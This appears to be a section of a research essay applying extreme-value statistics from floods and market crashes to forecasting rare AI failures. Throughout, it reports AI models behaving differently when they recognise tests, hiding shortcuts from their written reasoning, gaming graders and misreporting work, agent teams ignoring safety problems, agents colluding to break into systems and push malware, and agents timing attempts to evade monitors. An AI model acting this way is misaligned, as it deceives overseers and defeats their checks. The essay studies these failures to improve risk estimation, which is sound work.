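Work on this problem began with the narrower question of how often a small model's most likely next token would be one particular token, given random inputs from a specified distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, presents methods for estimating this. Some use importance sampling on the inputs. Others split the model's internal activity into two parts and recombine the parts from different inputs, so that n inputs yield n² combinations.

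*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes how both approaches fail for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The input search often finds no input that triggers the token, so its estimate is zero. The recombination method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

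Parulekar and Liu's alternative is splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. At each step the analyst keeps the cases closest to the event and randomly varies copies of them. Parulekar and Liu apply this to the internal activity of models with one, two and four layers. Splitting did best in the one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older recombination method could do better because it erred towards overestimates. The best estimator may therefore differ between a developer who fears a catastrophe and one who mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

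Other researchers have applied related ideas to full-sized language models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and regularly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They judge this from the model's internal activity, so they don't need an altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts tools from statistical physics and computational chemistry. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they do not show how well the tools work for harmful behaviour.

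*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts. The method needs only a model's replies, so it can be used on commercial models. It turns random numbers into strings of tokens, sends them to the model as prompts, and moves step by step towards prompts that produce worse behaviour. If each step keeps a tenth of the prompts, and 20 of 100 prompts reach the target level after three steps, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

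Eshra and colleagues estimated how often ten open-weight models produced extremely long or repetitive answers, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extreme length. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate. But the results varied substantially depending on which second model's vocabulary supplied the tokens for the prompts, because each vocabulary produces a different set of prompts. The probabilities can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in real use.

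## Which failure patterns carry over to AI

Forecasts of rare AI behaviour use the same mathematics as forecasts of floods and crashes, so they can go wrong in the same ways. The calculation can be wrong, as in Venezuela, where hydrologists ruled out a heavy tail in advance. A better analysis of the same rainfall cut the estimated return period of the 1999 storm from millions of years to hundreds. But better statistics can't supply events that the data don't contain, which was the main problem on the Ahr and in the Swiss currency market. The Ahr gauge had recorded no great flood, and the franc's daily returns were measured under a policy that was about to end.

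The other four cases fall in between. The choice of threshold changed the price of Danish fire insurance even though the data were good. Analysts of share prices, storms and bank losses had to extrapolate far beyond their records, and those records also mixed different periods or kinds of event.

| Pattern | Case that shows it | AI counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result depends on the threshold | Danish fires | Forecasts from the ten highest scores | Partly |
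| Tail type assumed in advance | Venezuela's rainfall | Straight line fitted to the scores | Carries over |
| Record too short | Ahr flood | No AI catastrophe on record | Partly |
| Different kinds of event in one sample | Ahr flood, bank losses | Ordinary errors and deliberate misconduct | Carries over |
| Events not independent | 1987 crash | Copies of one model with the same faults | Carries over |
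| Change in the process | Swiss franc, 1987 crash | New models, new uses, recognition of tests | Carries over |
| Warning signs suppressed | Swiss franc | Training that hides misbehaviour | Carries over |
| Growing exposure | Windstorm losses | More use and more powerful agents | Partly |
| Infinite mean | Bank losses | Probability of a failure | Does not |
| Infinite mean | Bank losses | Harm from one failure | Partly |
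| Errors in measuring events | Ahr flood | Mistakes by automated judges | Carries over |

### Threshold and tail type

Jones and colleagues always fit their line to the ten highest scores. These are the top 10% of an evaluation with 100 queries and the top 1% of one with 1,000, so the threshold rises as the evaluation grows. A higher threshold reduces the bias, but the estimated slope stays just as noisy because it still depends on only ten scores. Extreme value theorists recommend using more observations as the sample grows, but a smaller share of it.

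The threshold problem carries over only partly. A developer could repeat the forecast with 10, 30 and 100 scores and report how much the results differ, as McNeil did with several thresholds for the Danish fires. If the results differ too much, the developer can write more queries, whereas an insurer has to wait for more fires.

The assumed tail type is harder to defend. The straight line fixes the xi of the scores at zero, so each tenfold increase in queries raises the highest score by the same amount. With any other xi, each rise in the highest score is 10^xi times the previous one.

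The effect is large even for small values of xi. Take the earlier example, in which the top 1% of queries reach an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the top 0.1% reach 10^−4. Keeping those two points fixed and changing only xi gives these forecasts for the one-in-a-million query:

| xi of the scores | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.004 |
| −0.1 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
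| 0.2 | 0.71 |

With ten scores, the standard error of a fitted xi is about 0.3, which is too large to distinguish between any of these rows. With the top 1,000 of 100,000 queries, it would be about 0.03, small enough to rule out most of them. Developers can test the assumption much better than hydrologists could, but only over the range they have sampled. This failure pattern carries over to AI because the published method fixes xi without such a test, and because Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts for real prompts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

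### A long record of tests and none of catastrophes

When developers can safely provoke a failure in a test, a short record is seldom the main problem. The Ahr gauge recorded 74 yearly maxima, while Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of their misuse questions.

There is no record of AI catastrophes. Public chatbots built on large language models have been in wide use for about four years. As with tests that produce no failures, four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year at the 95% confidence level.

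Flood marks on a house in Dernau extended the Ahr's flood record. The closest equivalent for AI is a list of smaller incidents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three from the past year. In one, a large group of OpenAI agents covertly worked together to break into another company's systems. In another, Anthropic agents jointly pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. In the third, hackers divided a cyber campaign among several agents to get around safeguards.

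Such incidents show what can happen, but they can't support a tail estimate. They have no common measure of size, and even with one, a Hill estimate from three incidents would have a standard error of 58% of its value. People also learn only of the incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. An agent's misconduct may leave no visible damage, whereas a flood as large as the one in 1804 was hard to miss.

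### Errors and misconduct in one sample

A model can misreport its work because it made a mistake or because it is concealing something. If mistakes and concealment have different causes, we can learn little about rare concealment from a tail fitted to the common mistakes, just as hydrologists could learn little about the great summer floods on the Ahr from its winter floods.

Researchers can't yet reliably distinguish deceptive intent from a habit that happens to mislead. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the written reasoning before a false report often contains no plan to deceive. Typically, the model only writes that it will now summarise its work. The study leaves open how much of this behaviour comes from each cause.

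The same study has some evidence for a shared cause. Models that cheat more often on long tasks also make up more answers to impossible questions, such as those about a software tool that doesn't exist. If one tendency produces both, frequent minor failures could help predict rare serious ones. But the study calls this evidence weak, because each developer's priorities could also explain the correlation. A correlation across models also doesn't show that any one model's worst failures have the same cause as its ordinary ones.

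The evidence that failures depend on the situation is clearer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Each failure needs circumstances that an ordinary query doesn't provide.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by peralice, a user of the forum LessWrong, measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in a set of environments that offered tempting shortcuts. The rate was about zero in almost every environment and substantial in only two, which brought the average to about 10%. That average mostly reflects how many environments with substantial cheating the benchmark happens to include. A forecast for real use would need a separate rate for each kind of situation and an estimate of how often each kind occurs.

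### Copies of one model

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a query that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail. Suppose 1% of queries each have a 50% chance of causing a failure and the rest have none, so the average failure rate is 0.5%. Now suppose a second copy has to catch the first one's failures. If it failed independently at the same average rate, both would fail on 0.0025% of queries. But if it also has a 50% chance of failing on each of the same queries, both fail on 1% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which is 100 times as often.

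In general, the chance that two copies fail on the same query is the average of p², where p is the query's elicitation probability:

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

Dependence increases the variance. The increase is largest when failures are concentrated in a few queries, which is the situation tail forecasts are meant for.

Failures can also cluster in time because users copy each other. If 10,000 people try a prompt that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, the model gives about 100 harmful answers, all because of one weakness. Like a week of falling share prices, these answers contain much less information than 100 independent events.

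Teams of agents can create failures that a single agent would avoid. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents using five Anthropic models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445.

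In the teams, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases in the test set than the single agent's program, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often, and when they noticed a problem outside their own task, they more often ignored it or explained it away. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification.

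The experiment was designed to include a conflict between safety and cost, so it doesn't measure the probability of a rare event. It matters for forecasting because the gap between single agents and teams followed no simple pattern. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on another. A developer therefore can't estimate a team's failure rate by multiplying a single agent's rate by a fixed factor. All three of Anderson's incidents involved several agents, so this weakness also matters outside the laboratory.

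### New models and new uses

Anthropic released three versions of its most capable public model within five months. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) came out on 9 June, the *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 on 1 September and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. The first version was the newest for 12 weeks and the second for 10.

A model's behaviour can change a lot between versions. In one environment peralice tested, Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%. But such a regime change is easier to handle than the end of the Swiss currency floor, because the developer chooses the date and can repeat every test on the new model before releasing it.

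Changes in what users ask are harder to anticipate. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can partly correct for differences between test queries and real ones, but not for changes over time. A forecast for the first week may therefore be wrong a month later, once users have shared prompts that get around the safeguards.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make an estimate of its failure rate too low or too high. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

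The most direct recent evidence comes from a small experiment by peralice, who added a sentence to the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The test covered a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence may also have partly reminded the model to behave well, so recognising a test may not explain the whole drop.

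Anthropic's own audits also found an increase in evaluation awareness. The audits use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

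Other studies found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found limited effects on behaviour when models state that they are being tested. It also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. These results don't necessarily conflict with the newer results. If Fable 5.2 reacts to a sentence that Fable 5.1 largely ignored, findings about older models may not apply to newer models.

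A simple formula shows when recognition matters. Let w be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its failure rate in those tests and b its failure rate in the others. Then

measured rate = w a + (1 − w) b

Let b be the model's failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test. If it never suspects one in real use, b is also its true failure rate. Suppose it recognises 43% of tests and fails a fifth as often in those as in the rest. The true rate is then about 1.5 times the measured one, an error that is small compared with the errors in the tail forecasts. If it recognises 99% of tests and never fails in them, the true rate is 100 times the measured one. If it recognises every test, b can't be estimated from test results, however many tests are run.

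Models probably recognize tests most often where accurate results matter most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in practice. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, even if the details are realistic.

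Telling a model that it is in real use does not solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models from several families that were told this still put the probability of being tested at 15% to 55%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

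### Warning signs that training removes

The Swiss National Bank kept the exchange rate stable while pressure built up in its reserves. Training can have a similar effect on a model's written reasoning, which developers read to find shortcuts such as code that passes a grader's checks without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also covered the written reasoning.

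Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned openly fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by 61% when they had risen by 26%, and would have underestimated the final number by a factor of three.

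This was one small run outside any production model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The solutions still contained evidence of the shortcuts, but a tail fitted only to what a model writes about its own behaviour would miss that evidence.

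### Growing use and unlimited harm

The problem of growing exposure partly carries over to AI. Storm insurers had to adjust old losses for growth in the property they covered. AI developers can adjust a failure forecast for wider use more easily because they can count queries. Measuring how much damage each failure could do is harder. A mistaken command does far more harm in a company's main database than in a test folder, and users are giving agents more access.

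A failure probability can't exceed one, so its average is always finite. Forecasts of how often a model fails therefore can't have the infinite means that caused problems for banks, but forecasts of harm could. Jones and colleagues' aggregate risk counts a minor failure the same as a disaster, so it doesn't measure how much harm failures cause.

Suppose that the harm H from one failure has a power-law tail with index alpha, and that a model answers n queries a year with an average failure probability p. The yearly number of failures that cause harm above h is then about

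n p C h^(−alpha)

The harm level with a given return period is proportional to (n p)^(1/alpha), where n is the number of queries, p is the failure probability per query, and alpha is the tail index. There are too few AI incidents to estimate alpha. The closest data may be cyber losses, for which Chen and Wang cite alpha values between 0.6 and 0.7. If alpha is 0.65, ten times as many queries would raise the harm level for a given return period by a factor of about 35, and halving the failure probability would lower it by a factor of about 2.9.

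These figures only illustrate the formula, because nobody knows whether harm from AI has the same tail as cyber losses. Harm from AI has an upper limit, as bank losses do, but if xi is above 1, the calculated average still depends mostly on the limit the analyst chose. A developer could therefore forecast the number of failures accurately and still have no reliable estimate of the average harm.

### Mistakes by automated judges

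Nobody can read millions of outputs, so researchers use another model or a simple rule to decide which ones are harmful. If r is the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the judge misses and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags, then

flagged share = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and the judge misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. In a million outputs, the judge would flag about 100 harmless ones and about one real failure, so the uncorrected estimate would be about 100 times too high. That error is much larger than the spread in estimates for the 1804 flood on the Ahr, where the high estimate was 1.7 times the low one.

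People can correct many of the false alarms by reviewing the 101 flagged outputs, but they can't find missed failures that way, and random checks of the remaining outputs would rarely find one. Missing 10% of every kind of failure has little effect on the estimate, but if the judge misses nearly all failures of the most dangerous kind, the tail looks much too light, as it does when a loss record omits the largest losses.

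Importance sampling can magnify a single false alarm. In the earlier example, a harmful output from the altered model counts as 1/2,000, but an ordinary answer counts as about 1.25 because the altered model gives such answers less often than the original. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary answer among 500 samples, that adds 0.0025 to the estimate. The true probability was 0.0001, so this one mistake raises the estimate to about 26 times the true value.

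Defining harm requires another choice of threshold. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted outputs scoring at least 0.75 as harmful. In one of their experiments, Jones and colleagues checked only whether a keyword appeared in the output. This check would count a safety warning containing the keyword as harmful but miss dangerous instructions that did not use it.

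Human reviewers can be wrong too. When peralice first skimmed the transcripts that the graders had flagged as cheating, the flags looked like false alarms because of how Fable 5.2 described its work. A closer check showed that the numbers in the model's description differed from those in its code.

### What AI developers can do that hydrologists can't

AI researchers can run experiments to identify causes, whereas a tail fitted to past data only describes what happened. Peralice changed one sentence and measured the effect, and Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and team structure about 30 times. In finance, nobody can replay October 1987 without portfolio insurance to see whether share prices would still have crashed.

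AI researchers can also choose the inputs they test, whereas hydrologists have to wait for more summer storms. They can write thousands of queries about one dangerous subject and test each in many wordings. To estimate the failure rate in real use, they still need to know how often users send such queries.

Access to a model's internals is the largest advantage. Angell and colleagues built their altered models by recording the average internal activity for safe examples and for unsafe ones, then adding the difference to the model's activity as it wrote. They could make harmful answers more or less common by scaling the difference. The altered model wrote the opening of some answers and the original completed them, which kept the outputs closer to what the original would produce.

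The same approach might help when models recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity and made it behave more as it does in real use. A developer could run the same tests with and without such a change and use the difference to estimate how much recognition lowers the measured failure rate. But the change might also affect other behaviour, so the difference might not come from recognition alone.

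### The case for fitting tails

The main argument for tail fitting is that the alternatives are often worse. A developer who only counts failures can't tell a model that was never close to failing from one that came close many times, but one who measures elicitation probabilities can. In Venezuela, even an uncertain GEV fit would have been a much better guide than the Gumbel estimate.

A forecast can also be useful when its absolute level is wrong. If a developer tests two versions of a model on the same queries, some errors may shift both forecasts in the same direction, so comparing them can still show which version is safer. The comparison is less reliable if one version recognises tests more often than the other. Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to divide computing time between models that search for successful attacks. In that task, a poor forecast wastes some computing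 time but doesn't lead to an unsafe release.

Developers can check a tail forecast against a larger set of queries before relying on it, as Jones and colleagues did. Flood forecasters would need centuries for an equivalent test. A successful check supports extrapolating over a similar distance for similar queries, but not for a different model or a behaviour with a different cause.

### The case for judgement and structural analysis

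Critics of tail fitting can cite the Swiss franc, whose past returns contained almost no information about the end of its currency floor. The central bank's reserves and option prices were more informative. Similarly, the best evidence about an AI catastrophe may be what a model can do, what it has access to and how it behaved in earlier incidents, none of which appears in a list of elicitation probabilities.

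Anthropic used expert judgement in September 2026, when its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The card cited recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and there is no obvious way to include that information in a tail fit. But neither "low" nor "very low" has a number attached, so nobody can later check whether the rating was accurate. Expert judgement also has a mixed record, as the hurricane rates that RMS set for 2006 to 2010 showed.

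Structural analysis breaks a disaster into steps, as hurricane models do with storms, damage and insurance payments. For an AI agent, the calculation might be

P(harm) = P(attempt) · P(monitor misses it | attempt) · P(serious harm | missed attempt)

If the three probabilities are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, their product is 1 in 100 million. Testing each step separately takes far fewer trials than waiting for the whole sequence to occur. But the second probability, the monitor's miss rate, must apply to the attempts the agent would make. If the agent acts mainly when the monitor is likely to miss it, the miss rate might be 1 in 2, and the product would be 50 times higher. This dependence is especially likely if the agent and the monitor are copies of the same model.

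A structural analysis can also omit a step or a route to disaster that nobody thought of. Google's report sets out the threat models and key assumptions behind its assessment of the risk of losing control of a model, so readers can at least see what the conclusion depends on. Hurricane modellers could check parts of their models against records of thousands of damaged buildings, but AI developers have no comparable record for the final step to disaster.

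Developers can use tail forecasts and access limits together. If they can provoke harmful attempts in tests, they could use a tail forecast to estimate the probability of an attempt. They couldn't use it to estimate the probability of serious harm, which also depends on what the agent can access and how people respond. But they can reduce that harm without estimating a tail index, for example by denying the agent the write access it would need to delete a database.
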